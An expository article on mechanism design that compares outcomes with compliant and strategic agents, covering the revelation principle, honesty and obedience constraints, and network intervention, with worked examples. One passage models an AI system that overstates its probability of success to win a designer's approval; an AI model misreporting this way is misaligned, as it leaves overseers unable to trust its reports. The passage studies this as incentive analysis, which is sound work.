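# When a designer can match the outcome of compliant agents, and when strategic agents prevent it

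## The benchmark of compliant agents and the two ways of departing from it

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and pursue their own interests. It covers auctions, voting procedures, taxes, monopoly regulation and the sharing of congested networks. The subject began with Leonid Hurwicz's papers of 1960 and 1972, and in 2007 Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for it. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls it the engineering side of economic theory. Most theorists predict the outcomes of existing institutions, while a designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for an institution that would produce it.

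That search would be fairly easy if people followed the rules. Ledyard (1989), in *Incentive Compatibility*, gives two examples of procedures that would then work: equal division, for a fair settlement, and pricing at marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), for an efficient use of resources. But participants may gain by breaking the rules. The designer's resulting loss can be measured only against what the designer could get from people who never lie and always do as they are told. Canzian, Xiao and colleagues (2012), in *Designing Information Revelation and Intervention with an Application to Flow Control*, pose the problem this way for the manager of a communication network, and call such users compliant. The manager can get just as much from self-interested users in some environments, but in others no set of rules makes this possible.

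### Who knows what, and who moves when

The designer is whoever sets the rules, such as a government, an auctioneer, an employer or a network manager. Some papers call the designer the principal, planner or mediator. The agents are the people or firms the rules apply to. Each agent's *type* is its private information, such as what a household would pay for a new bridge or how cheaply a firm can produce.

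The designer does not know the agents' types but knows the probability of each combination. Each agent knows these probabilities and its own type. This way of modelling ignorance goes back to Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, where the players' beliefs are mostly conditional probabilities derived from one basic distribution. For instance, a farmer with a poor harvest may conclude that the neighbours probably had one too.

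Events then follow an order that Canzian and colleagues set out in five stages:

1. The designer announces the mechanism, the rule that turns reports into everything that follows.
2. Each agent sends a report, true or false.
3. The designer sends each agent a message, typically a recommended action.
4. Each agent chooses an action.
5. The designer observes the actions and intervenes as the rule prescribes.

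In their network the intervention is a punishment, but in other settings it is a payment or a fine. The steps also vary between models. In the restatement of Myerson's 1982 model in *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022), the designer moves before the agent acts. An auction needs only the reports and a final settlement, because the bidders take no further action.

Every agent has a *utility*, a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent. It can depend on all the actions, all the types and what the designer does at the end. The designer's own utility is its objective, which may be revenue, the agents' total welfare or anything else. An agent's strategy is a plan for what to report for each type it might have, and how to act for each type and message it might receive. The strategies form a *Bayesian equilibrium* if no agent, whatever its type, can raise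 its expected utility by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. For honesty to be an equilibrium, it must therefore do at least as well as any other strategy on average over the types the others might have, though an agent may still regret it in a particular case.

### Lying and disobeying

A self-interested agent can depart from the designer's wishes by lying at stage 2 or disobeying at stage 4. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, uses the standard terms *adverse selection* for the problem of getting people to share private information honestly and *moral hazard* for the problem of getting them to take the right action when others cannot observe it. Adverse selection arises when farmers must split the cost of a drainage system, because each does better by claiming to need the drain less than he does. Moral hazard arises when a firm's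 owners hire a manager on a flat salary, because they see whether a project succeeds but not how hard the manager worked. An agent can also do both, lying in order to profit from disobeying later.

Myerson gives a small example of adverse selection. A seller owns one object, which is worth either $0 or $80 to him. A potential buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each value has probability one half, the traders' values are independent, and each trader knows only his or her own. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, proposes a trade at the price halfway between the two.

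Suppose the buyer is honest and the object is worth $0 to the seller. If the seller admits this, he sells at $10 or $50 with equal probability, for an expected profit of $30. If he claims it is worth $80 to him, he sells only if the buyer values it at $100, but the price is then $90, so his expected profit is $45. The plan fails because he lies to earn the higher profit.

### The benchmark and the gap

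With compliant agents the mediator has no such worry. They report the truth, the designer works out the best thing to do for that combination of types, and they do it. The *benchmark* is what this is worth to the designer on average:

B = Σₜ P(t) · maxₓ U₀(x, t)

Here t is a combination of types, P(t) is its probability, U₀ is the designer's objective, and x is everything the designer can decide or order, including the agents' actions and the designer's own payments or punishments. The formula has no incentive constraint. In the network of Canzian and colleagues, the manager always prefers not to punish, so the best x is the ideal level of use for each user and no punishment.

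If the mediator's objective is the traders' total gain, the object should change hands unless it is worth $80 to the seller and $20 to the buyer. The four equally likely combinations then yield gains of $100, $20, $20 and $0, so the benchmark is their average, $35. The price does not affect this figure because it only moves money between the traders.

Now let V be the highest expected value that the designer can get from strategic agents, over all mechanisms and all their equilibria. The *gap* is B − V. (Some authors prefer a ratio of the two, which they call the enforcement value.)

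The gap cannot be negative. In any equilibrium of any mechanism, however much agents lie and disobey, each combination of types leads to some actions and payments, or to a lottery over them. A designer with compliant agents could learn the types and order the same outcomes, so this plan cannot be worth more than B, the value of the best plan. Canzian and colleagues make the same point in terms of optimisation. Strategic users add constraints to the problem the manager would face with compliant users, and adding constraints never raises a maximum. If the best plan for compliant agents already satisfies those constraints, the gap is zero.

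The argument requires the designer to have the same tools in both cases. A negative gap is probably a mistake that comes from letting the designer charge fees to strategic agents but not to compliant ones.

In the trading example the gap is positive. Myerson requires that neither trader expect to lose by taking part and that the money pass only between the two of them. Under these conditions, the mediator does best by sometimes blocking a good trade to make lying less attractive. If both traders report the values that make them keenest to deal ($0 for the seller and $100 for the buyer), they trade at $50. If only one of them does, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the keen one a profit of $20. A seller with a value of $0 then expects $33.33 whether he is honest or claims $80, so he has no reason to lie. The traders' total expected gain is (100 + 2 × 5/6 × 20)/4, which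 is also $33.33. The gap is therefore $1.67, all of it due to the one-in-six chance that a profitable trade is blocked when only one trader is keen.

### Three figures that resemble the benchmark

It is easy to confuse the benchmark with other natural reference points. All of them have a value in the trading example:

| Situation | Expected total gain |
|---|---|
| No mediator; the seller names a price and the buyer takes it or leaves it | $30.00 |
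| The best mechanism for strategic traders | $33.33 |
| Compliant traders (the benchmark) | $35.00 |
| A mediator who already knows both values | $35.00 |

The $30 is the outcome when nobody designs anything. Whatever the object is worth to him, the seller does best to ask for just under $100, and he loses every sale to the buyer who values it at $20. In the network manager's problem, the corresponding outcome is the equilibrium with the punishing device switched off. Canzian and colleagues assume that users then load the network more heavily than the manager would like. The difference between the outcome without design and the benchmark, $5 in the seller's example, is the loss from having no designer. The gap is the part of that loss that even the best designer cannot remove. "No design" always means some customary game, and a different custom can give a different number.

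The $33.33 is the *second best*. Economists call a mechanism incentive efficient if it does as well as possible for the agents given their incentives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey that accompanied the Nobel prize, explains that the field needed this weaker standard because classical efficiency is generally unattainable when information is private. A claim that a market is incentive efficient is therefore about V, and leaves open how far V lies below B.

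Maskin calls the design problem trivial when the designer already knows every agent's type, since a government that knew which public works were best could mandate them by law. When communication is free and complete, compliant agents tell the designer everything it is missing, so the benchmark matches the optimum of a designer who knew every type from the start.

Even compliant agents can fall short of the best outcome if they cannot report what they know. Suppose the traders could send no messages, so that one of them had to decide alone whether the object changes hands. The best instruction to a compliant buyer would be to take it whenever she values it at $100, and the expected gain would drop to $30 even though no one lied or disobeyed. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's theory of teams (1972) deals with such losses, which come from limits on communication among people who share a goal.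 The benchmark here assumes free and complete communication, so any shortfall from it measures only the loss caused by self-interest.

### Nearly reaching it, and reaching it only sometimes

A mechanism attains the benchmark exactly if it has an equilibrium worth B. The benchmark is attained approximately if, for any positive shortfall, however small, some mechanism comes at least that close to B. The distinction matters because a best mechanism need not exist. Gan and colleagues identify cases where the designer can get as close as it likes to the highest value but cannot reach it. V then has to mean the limit of what the designer can achieve, and a gap of zero does not guarantee that any single mechanism attains B. A gap can also be positive in every finite case and still shrink. The Academy's survey reports this for double auctions, markets where buyers and sellers both post prices, which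 become more efficient as the number of traders grows.

Another weakness of the definition of V is that it requires only "an equilibrium". Many mechanisms have several, and V is based on the best one for the designer. The plan that splits the difference between the traders' stated values has three equilibria in Myerson's analysis. In one the seller always claims $80, in another the buyer always claims $20, and in the third each of them lies with probability 0.6 when keen to trade. The total expected gain is $30 in each of the first two and $20 in the third. Leininger, Linhart and Radner, whose work the Academy cites, found infinitely many equilibria in double auctions, with welfare anywhere from the second best down to zero. *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users* (2010) notes that when there are several equilibria, a network manager may be unable to predict which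 one the users will play.

The goal of implementation theory, which Maskin founded in the 1970s, is therefore to design mechanisms in which every equilibrium is optimal. Maskin illustrates this with an energy authority that must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Both know whether the world is in state 1 or state 2, but the authority does not. It wants a fuel that each consumer ranks first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2.

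| | Ranking in state 1 | Ranking in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority cannot reliably learn the state by asking Alice and Bob and tossing a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil in both, so he always reports state 1. Because their reports always conflict, the authority tosses the coin every time and is right half the time.

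Maskin's solution has Alice choose a row and Bob a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is Top, so they get oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is Right, so they get gas. The authority reaches its benchmark without knowing the state. Because each state has only one equilibrium, the authority also doesn't have to rely on Alice and Bob to settle on the right one.

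### Why the designer has to bind itself

All of this assumes *commitment*, meaning that the designer carries out the rule it announced even if it would later prefer not to. Canzian and colleagues explain why threats don't work otherwise. Suppose the manager can punish heavy users by jamming their connections. Jamming also hurts the manager's objective, and it can't change what the users have already done. A manager who is free to choose after the users have acted will therefore not jam. The users foresee this and behave as if jamming were impossible. A manager who cannot back out gets better behaviour, and if the threat is strong enough, never has to carry it out.

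Agents may also withhold information when a designer cannot commit to how it will use it. A buyer who admits in January to valuing a product highly may face a higher price in February, and a buyer who expects this will not admit it. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) studies designers who can bind themselves for only one period at a time. In addition to the constraints that concern the agents, such a designer's later actions must be in its own interest when it takes them, given what it has learned. Doval and Skreta cite earlier work showing that, under some conditions, a monopolist who sells durable goods without commitment loses essentially all its profit.

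Myerson gives a numerical example of a ruler who wants foreign investment but could seize the capital once it arrives. If investors could rely on the ruler's word, the best plan would bring in 88 units of capital, and the ruler's future income would be worth 56. An absolute ruler cannot credibly promise to leave even a small investment alone, so nobody invests, and the ruler's income, which comes only from natural resources, is worth about 34.6. The ruler does best by becoming easier to overthrow. If the ruler would lose power with a probability of about one half after attempting a seizure, investors will bring in 52.4 units. The ruler's position is then worth about 43.2, after accounting for the added risk of losing power over a false alarm.

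## Honesty and obedience as constraints on the designer

V is the maximum over all mechanisms and all equilibria of each. A mechanism might involve several rounds of questions, let agents overhear one another, or give them vague hints instead of instructions, so no list of mechanisms could be complete. The *revelation principle* narrows the search to *direct mechanisms*, in which each agent privately reports its type and the designer privately recommends an action to each. Whatever a designer can achieve in an equilibrium of any mechanism, it can also achieve with a direct mechanism in which honesty and obedience are an equilibrium.

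Myerson recounts that several economists found the revelation principle independently in the late 1970s, building on ideas of Allan Gibbard and Robert Aumann. Myerson (1982) proved it in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* for agents who have private information and also choose hidden actions, so it covers both lying and disobedience.

### Lying on the agents' behalf

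The proof starts from any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, however much the agents lie and disobey. The equilibrium specifies what each agent would report and do for each type it might have. A mediator who knows the equilibrium can therefore do the lying and disobeying for them:

1. Each agent tells the mediator its type in confidence.
2. The mediator works out the report, possibly false, that each agent would have sent in the original mechanism.
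3. The mediator runs the original mechanism on those reports and notes the message each agent would have received.
4. The mediator works out the action, possibly disobedient, that each agent would have taken after that message, and recommends it.

If everyone is honest and obedient, each combination of types leads to the same outcomes as in the original mechanism. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator or ignoring the recommendation, it could have made the same gain in the original mechanism by behaving as the type it reported would and then changing its action. But the original strategies were an equilibrium, so no such gain existed.

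The plan that splits the difference between two traders' stated values illustrates the conversion. In one of its equilibria, a keen trader (a seller with a value of $0 or a buyer with a value of $100) exaggerates with probability 0.6. In the equivalent honest plan, the mediator exaggerates each keen trader's report independently with that probability. When both traders say they are keen, trade fails only if the mediator exaggerates both reports, so they trade with probability 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. When only one is keen, they trade with probability 0.4. The expected total gain is (0.64 × 100 + 2 × 0.4 × 20)/4 = $20, the same as when the traders themselves exaggerated. A keen seller now expects $18 from honesty and $18 from claiming $80, so has no reason to lie.

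The conversion lets the designer search only among honest and obedient plans without missing any achievable outcome, though it does not improve a bad outcome.

The mediator has to hear the buyer and seller separately and keep their reports confidential. In the best plan for these traders, a keen seller who learned before reporting that the buyer was keen would expect 5/6 × $80 = $66.67 from claiming $80, but only $50 from reporting honestly.

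### The combined inequality

Let π(x | r) be the probability that the designer's plan selects x when the agents report r. As in the benchmark formula, x contains the agents' actions, which are now recommendations, and the designer's own move. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, restate Myerson's condition for incentive compatibility, which for a single designer comes to this:

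Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · π(x | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(x, t) ≥ Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · π(x | rᵢ, t₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(x₋ᵢ, δ(xᵢ), t)

Both sums run over the other agents' types, t₋ᵢ, and over all x. The left side is agent i's expected payoff when its type is tᵢ and everyone is honest and obedient. The right side is its expected payoff when it alone deviates by reporting rᵢ and then following a reaction rule δ, which turns each recommended action xᵢ into the action it takes. The other agents still take their recommended actions, x₋ᵢ. The inequality must hold for every agent, every true type, every report and every reaction rule.

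If δ means "do as you are told", the inequality is an honesty constraint. If rᵢ is the true type, the inequality is an obedience constraint. In the remaining cases, the agent deviates jointly by both lying and disobeying.

Both sides of each incentive constraint are linear in the probabilities π, and so is the designer's expected objective. With finitely many types and actions, finding V is therefore a *linear program*, the maximisation of a linear function subject to linear inequalities, which standard software can solve. Some plan always satisfies the constraints, because the designer can fix its own move and recommend an equilibrium of the game the agents then play. Solving the same program without the incentive constraints gives B.

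The number of reaction rules grows quickly. An agent with three types and four actions has 4⁴ = 256 rules, which gives 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 combinations of type, report and rule. But an agent can choose its best reply to each recommendation separately, so in their one-agent version, Gan and colleagues replace the list of rules with a maximum over the agent's actions inside the sum. A standard reformulation then replaces each maximum with an extra variable that must be at least as large as the payoff from every action, which reduces the count to 153 inequalities.

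### Joint deviations

An agent may lie because it intends to disobey. A designer will miss this if they check honesty only on the assumption that agents obey, and obedience only on the assumption that agents are honest.

Suppose a firm asks a sales employee whether a client abroad wants a visit. An employee who says yes gets a $300 allowance and an instruction to travel. One who says no gets nothing and an instruction to stay at home. The trip costs the employee $350 in money and trouble. Visiting a client who wants a visit earns the employee goodwill worth $400, and the firm can observe neither the trip nor the goodwill. The employee's payoffs are:

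| | Client, obeys | Client, disobeys | No client, obeys | No client, disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says there is a client | $350 | $300 | −$50 | $300 |
| Says there is none | $0 | $50 | $0 | −$350 |

An employee who will certainly obey does best to be honest, because honesty earns $350 instead of $0 with a client, and $0 instead of −$50 without one. An honest employee also does best to obey. The plan still fails because an employee with no client can claim to have one, keep the allowance and stay at home.

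Any allowance from −$50 (a fee for travelling) to $350 passes the separate checks, but only an allowance of zero satisfies the combined inequality. If the allowance were positive, employees without a client would claim it. If it were negative, employees with a client would deny having one and travel anyway.

The same problem can arise when firms compete on price. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023) describes a class of games in which players can exploit a region of obedient plans by lying and then disobeying. To prevent this, the plan must also make the other players' actions move in the right direction as a player's report changes.

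Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2022), in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments*, give a condition under which the separate checks do suffice. In their main example a platform knows which product a consumer wants and sells this information to competing merchants, as recommendations about what to offer. A merchant's type is its profit margin. The condition has two parts:

- The types and the unknown state of the world (the consumer's taste) are all independent of one another.
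- Before payments, each buyer's utility is its own type, which is never negative, multiplied by a payoff that depends only on the actions and the state.

If a merchant with margin v reports v′ and then obeys, honesty ensures that it does no better than by telling the truth. Disobeying after the lie doesn't help either. Because of independence, the recommendations that follow a report of v′ carry the same information whatever the merchant's true margin. A merchant whose margin really is v′ does best to follow them. Replacing v′ with v scales the payoffs without changing the ranking of actions, so the merchant who lied also does best to follow them. In the travel example, the condition fails because the employee's type determines which action is better.

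Separating the two constraints makes it easier to see which one causes a gap between the outcomes with compliant and strategic agents. Suppose there are two merchants and two equally likely tastes, and competition is so fierce that when a merchant makes the right choice, an equally profitable rival loses more than the merchant gains. When their margins are close, the merchants' total profit is highest if both offer the wrong product. But a merchant that expected wrong advice would do the opposite, so obedience requires the advice to each type of merchant to be right at least half the time. The best obedient plan gives a merchant the right advice whenever its rival's margin is below the median, where the harm is smallest, and otherwise only if its own margin is high enough to justify the harm. Bonatti and colleagues show that suitable payments then make the merchants honest, so obedience accounts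 for the whole gap.

Employment contracts often involve both hidden ability and hidden effort. *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Swinkels, Chade and Castro-Pires, 2024) gives simple tests of whether a designer can analyse the two separately and combine the answers.

### A test for a zero gap

A designer can often tell whether the gap is zero by examining only one plan. Suppose that for each combination of types t that can occur, exactly one choice x\*(t) is best for the designer. An equilibrium worth B must then produce x\*(t) every time, because no other combination can yield more than its maximum to make up for a loss. By the revelation principle, if any equilibrium of any mechanism does this, the direct mechanism that selects x\*(t) is incentive compatible. With finitely many types and actions, the gap is therefore zero exactly when this plan satisfies the combined inequality,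 so a designer who finds a single violation knows that the gap is positive without computing V.

In *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, Myerson adapts an example of Aumann's that applies the test to obedience alone. Two players with no private information each choose to press or to yield. If both yield, they get 4 each. If only one presses, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both press, they get nothing. For a designer who wants the highest total, the benchmark is 8, which requires both to yield. A player who expects the other to yield can get 5 instead of 4 by pressing, so the plan fails and the gap is positive.

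In the linear program's solution, the mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only that player's own action. A player told to yield then thinks the other is equally likely to press or yield, and expects 2.5 from either action. Each player expects 3.33 overall, so V is 6.67 and the gap is 1.33.

The benchmark often leaves part of the mechanism open. A designer who cares only about the agents' total gain is indifferent to payments among them, so the benchmark can be matched if *some* payment rule satisfies the constraints. In the trading example, suppose the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Let y be the price when a keen seller meets a buyer who values the object at $20, let 100 − y be the price in the mirror-image case, and let the price be $50 when both are keen.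 A keen seller expects y/2 + 25 from honesty and (100 − y)/2 from claiming $80, so honesty requires y to be at least $25. But the buyer who values the object at $20 will not pay more than that, so no value of y satisfies both constraints. Asymmetric prices would not help, since averaging any successful plan with its mirror image would yield a symmetric plan that also worked. If the trades with only one keen party go ahead only with probability q, honesty requires q ≤ 25/(50 − y). At a price of $20 this limit is 5/6, the probability in Myerson's best plan.

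A designer who acts after seeing what the agents did has a similar freedom. Compliant agents never disobey, so the benchmark plan doesn't specify what happens to an agent caught disobeying. The designer can therefore threaten that agent with the harshest available punishment without lowering the plan's value. This threat helps satisfy every inequality in which the agent's disobedience would be detected. It doesn't deter an agent from lying about its type and then obeying, because the designer can't distinguish that agent from an honest agent of another type. The benchmark plan must make such lies unprofitable without punishment.

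When several plans tie for best, the designer can also mix them, and the gap is zero if any mixture passes.

### Several designers at once

The revelation principle gives a single designer a well-defined best plan. When there are several designers, each with its own agents, each designer's constraints may depend on what the other designers do. Forges and colleagues give a minimal example in which the designers can never settle on their plans. Two firms have one employee each, and each owner wants the employee to work. Employee 1 loses 1 by working if employee 2 also works, employee 2 loses 1 by working if employee 1 rests, and otherwise neither loses anything by working.

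If employee 2 rests, the first owner can get employee 1 to work. The second owner can then get employee 2 to work, but once that happens, employee 1 will no longer agree to work. Employee 2 then refuses too, and the cycle starts again. Each owner has a best plan against any fixed plan of the other's, but no two plans are each best against the other.

The revelation principle can fail when designers compete for the same agents, because an agent may know what rival designers are offering, and a report of its type omits this information. Forges and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that each agent sees only its own designer's mechanism.

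### Judging a mechanism by a bad equilibrium

The simulation argument reproduces one equilibrium of the original mechanism, but the new mechanism may have others. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, studies designers who value a mechanism somewhere between its worst and best equilibrium, in a way that varies continuously with the equilibrium payoffs. The paper shows that such a designer can rely on honest direct mechanisms in every environment if and only if the designer always assumes the best equilibrium.

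Whitmeyer's simplest example has two agents, each with type 0 or 1, independently and with equal odds. A direct mechanism implements whatever pair of types they report. Each agent gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Suppose the designer gets 9 if both are honest, 5 if both lie and 3 if only one lies. Both agents always being honest is an equilibrium, and so is both always lying. In every other equilibrium, each agent lies half the time on average, and the designer's expected payoff is 9/4 + 5/4 + 3/2 = 5.

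The designer can make honesty the only equilibrium by giving each agent a third message, with outcomes that make it better than any lie but worse than the truth once nobody lies. This guarantees the designer 9, even though nobody ever sends the third message. A direct mechanism cannot do this, because to be worth 9 it must give each of the four pairs of types its own outcome. That takes both of the reports available to each agent, so none is left to serve as a deterrent. For a cautious designer, then, passing the test for a zero gap means only that the benchmark can be reached if the agents settle on the right equilibrium.

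Unrestricted payments largely remove the problem when types are independent and each agent's utility depends only on its own type, the outcome and money. Whitmeyer shows that the designer can then come as close as it likes to any equilibrium payoff with a direct mechanism in which honesty is the only equilibrium. The designer adds side bets on the agents' reports. If the others are honest, every bet is worth zero on average, so honesty remains as attractive as before. If some reports come up too often or too rarely, someone can profit from the bets, and with large enough stakes such reporting cannot be an equilibrium. If the frequencies are right, each agent faces the same prospects as if the others were honest, and honesty is strictly best.

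To match the outcome of compliant agents without knowing the probabilities of the types, a designer must be optimistic about equilibria and judge each mechanism by the most favourable probabilities it considers possible. All the probabilities it considers possible must also give each agent the same beliefs about the others. If at least two agents have two or more types, this last condition holds only when the designer considers a single set of probabilities possible, which means it must know them. The agents know the probabilities but do not reveal them in a mechanism where they report only their types. If they report the probabilities too, optimism about equilibria is enough, as it is when the designer knows the probabilities.

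Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, proves a companion result for designers who only send messages before a game. If the state of the world is uncertain, again only an optimist can always restrict messages to recommended actions without loss, because telling agents more can eliminate a bad equilibrium. If nothing is uncertain, a complete pessimist can do so too. The agents can always ignore the messages and play any equilibrium of the original game, so no scheme can raise the worst case above the worst of those equilibria. The designer can guarantee that much by recommending the worst equilibrium.

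### Reaching the benchmark through false reports

The simulation may also require a mechanism that the designer is not free to use. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent, such as an AI system, that knows the probability p that an action it wants to take will succeed. The agent reports a probability r, and a fixed scoring rule rewards accuracy. The designer controls only which reports win approval, and wants to approve the action exactly when p is above a break-even level.

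Suppose that level is 0.6, that misreporting lowers the agent's utility by (p − r)², and that approval raises it by 0.04. If the designer approves reports of 0.6 or more, every agent with p above 0.4 will claim at least 0.6, and the designer approves too many. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 solves the problem. An agent with p = 0.6 would lose exactly 0.04 by claiming 0.8, so only agents above 0.6 find the claim worthwhile. The designer reaches the benchmark, although every agent between 0.6 and 0.8 overstates its chances. The method works as long as approval is worth no more than 0.16, the utility an agent with p = 0.6 would lose by claiming certainty.

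In a restricted class like this one, a violated honesty constraint does not prove that the gap is positive. An honest direct mechanism with the same approvals exists, but it must charge for approval exactly what approval is worth to the agent, and this designer cannot charge the agent. Lovén and Tarkoma show that allowing charges would make the reports truthful but would not increase welfare.

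## Shared resources with a device that can punish

Most protocols for sharing a network work well only if everyone follows them. Someone who reprograms a phone or laptop can take more than a fair share of a wireless channel, and many networks have no billing system that could charge for the extra use. Jaeok Park and Mihaela van der Schaar propose a remedy in *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users*: a device inside the network that monitors users and degrades the service if they misbehave. They call this *intervention*. Users cannot escape it while they are on the network. Because intervention acts directly on data rates, the designer does not need to know how much users would pay for a higher rate, as a designer setting prices would.

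Park and van der Schaar dealt only with disobedience. Canzian and colleagues added private information, and with it the reports and recommendations.

A small example in Luca Canzian's doctoral thesis separates the contributions of reports and threats. Canzian (2013), in *On the Design of Incentive Mechanisms in Wireless Networks*, considers two users and two channels, A and B. For each user, one channel has low quality and the other has medium or high quality, and all four combinations are equally likely. Two users on the same channel interfere with each other. The device can do nothing or jam both channels. Suppose a user's data rate on a channel is 1 with interference, and otherwise 3, 6 or 10 for low, medium or high quality. The expected total rates are then:

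| What the designer can use | Expected total rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| Reports and recommendations | 4 |
| A threat to jam | 11 |
| Reports, recommendations and a threat | 13.5 |
| Compliant users (the benchmark) | 14 |

Without a threat, each user does best to occupy both channels whatever the other does, so recommendations have no effect. With a threat but no reports, the designer can assign channel A to user 1 and channel B to user 2, and jam both if either user disobeys. Reports let the device give both users their better channel when they prefer different ones. If both prefer A, user 1 gets it, and if both prefer B, user 2 gets it.

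The last 0.5 comes from cases where both users want the same channel and it goes to the one for whom its quality is medium, although its quality is high for the other. A compliant user with medium quality would let the other have the channel, but a strategic one would claim high quality.

### Traffic through one server

The main application in Canzian and colleagues is flow control, in which n users send packets through a server with capacity μ. User i chooses a sending rate dᵢ, and its utility is

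Uᵢ = dᵢ^tᵢ · (μ − total rate)

The average delay in such a queue is 1/(μ − total rate), so this is the user's rate raised to the power tᵢ, divided by the delay. The type tᵢ measures how much the user cares about a high rate relative to a low delay. A video call would have a low type, and a large download would have a high one.

The designer maximises the geometric mean of the users' utilities, which rewards both high utilities and equal ones. Taking logarithms and setting the derivatives to zero gives dᵢ = tᵢ(μ − total rate)/n. Adding this up over all users and solving for the total gives the ideal rates:

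dᵢ\* = tᵢμ / (n + sum of all types)

Without the device, if the users know one another's types, each user sets dᵢ = tᵢ(μ − total rate). Their equilibrium rates are therefore tᵢμ/(1 + sum of all types). The denominator has 1 instead of n because each user ignores the delay it causes the other n − 1 users.

For example, if capacity is 1 and two users both have type 1, the ideal rate is 1/4 per user, which gives each user a utility of 0.125. In equilibrium, each user sends at 1/3 and gets 0.111. With n such users, equilibrium utility is 4n/(n + 1)² times the ideal, which is 89% for two users and 22% for sixteen.

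### The six assumptions

Canzian and colleagues prove their general results for environments that share six features. The first three concern the designer, and the other three describe the users' utilities when the device is idle:

- **A1.** Whatever the users do, the designer prefers the device to stay idle.
- **A2.** For each combination of types, exactly one combination of usage levels is best for the designer.
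- **A3.** A user's ideal usage rises smoothly with its type.
- **A4.** Each user has a single best usage level, given what the others do. Its utility rises up to that level and falls beyond it.
- **A5.** When others use more, extra usage becomes no more valuable to a user, so its best level does not rise.
- **A6.** There is an equilibrium in which nobody uses less than the ideal amount and some users use more.

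Flow control satisfies all six assumptions, and so do standard models of how radio transmitters set their power or take turns on a channel. The assumptions describe a congested resource that people overuse when nobody intervenes. They do not cover a resource that people neglect, such as a shared road that nobody wants to repair.

### An unused threat and an honest report

Since the designer's best plan for each combination of types is unique, the gap is zero only if that plan is incentive compatible. Proposition 1 of Canzian and colleagues turns this test into two requirements:

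1. For each combination of types, some threat makes the ideal usage an equilibrium without the device ever having to carry it out.
2. No type gains by lying if everyone then obeys and the device stays idle.

A strong device can meet the first requirement in flow control by sending junk traffic through the server as punishment, which increases everyone's delay. Canzian and colleagues use a rule that adds c units of junk for every unit by which a user exceeds its recommended rate. With n users at the ideal rates, c must be at least n − 1, so that a user who sends more bears the equivalent of the harm to the n − 1 others as well as its own.

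In the example with two users of type 1, suppose one sends at the recommended 0.25. Without the device, the other would prefer to send at 0.375, which would raise its utility from 0.125 to 0.141. With c = 1, the device would respond by adding 0.125 of junk, and that user's utility would drop to 0.094. A device that can send junk at a rate of μ/(1 + lowest type) is strong enough for every combination of types.

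If the types are public, this threat closes the gap completely. If they are private, the second requirement also matters. In *Intervention with Complete and Incomplete Information*, Canzian, Xiao and colleagues (2013) accordingly describe their flow-control scheme for public types as optimal and their two schemes for private types as "not always" optimal.

Suppose a user of type τ considers claiming a higher type τ′. The lie raises its own recommended rate and lowers everyone else's. If s is the sum of the other users' types, honesty is at least as good as lying when

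((n + s + τ′)/(n + s + τ))^(τ + 1) · (τ/τ′)^τ ≥ 1

The left side is the utility from honesty divided by the utility from lying, assuming that everyone obeys. According to Canzian and colleagues, the designer can achieve the benchmark if the condition holds for every pair of neighbouring types and all possible types of the other agents. Claims of a lower type don't need to be checked because no agent gains by making them.

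With two users and possible types 0.1 and 1, the left side is 1.158 if the other user's type is low and 1.051 if it is high, so a user with the lower type is honest. With types 0.9 and 1, the left side is about 0.955 in both cases, and a user with the lower type lies.

The difference comes from how much each user wants to send. If capacity is 1 and the other user has the low type, an honest user of type 0.1 gets a recommendation of 0.045. It would like to send roughly twice as much, but claiming type 1 would raise its recommendation to 0.323, far more than it wants. A user of type 0.9 also wants to send more than its recommendation, and claiming type 1 raises that recommendation only slightly.

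### Lying in order to send less

Under the two requirements, a user who obeys cannot gain by lying, and a user who reports honestly cannot gain by disobeying. Canzian and colleagues call it straightforward that a mechanism meeting both requirements is incentive compatible, but their formulas show that a user can still gain by lying and disobeying together.

Take two users with capacity 1, whose types are independently 0.1 or 1 with equal odds, and a device that punishes only overuse. A low type claims to be high. If the other user is low, the device recommends 0.323 to the liar and 0.032 to the other. If the other is high, it recommends 0.25 to both. The liar can therefore infer the other's type from its own recommendation. In both cases it prefers a much lower rate, 0.088 or 0.068, and the device does not react because nobody has exceeded a recommendation. The low type's utility is:

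| | Other is low | Other is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and obedient | 0.667 | 0.458 | 0.563 |
| Lies and obeys | 0.576 | 0.435 | 0.506 |
| Lies and sends at its own best rate | 0.690 | 0.521 | 0.606 |

The lie benefits the liar because it makes the other user send less. A high type who would have sent at 0.323 now sends at 0.25, which shortens the liar's delay.

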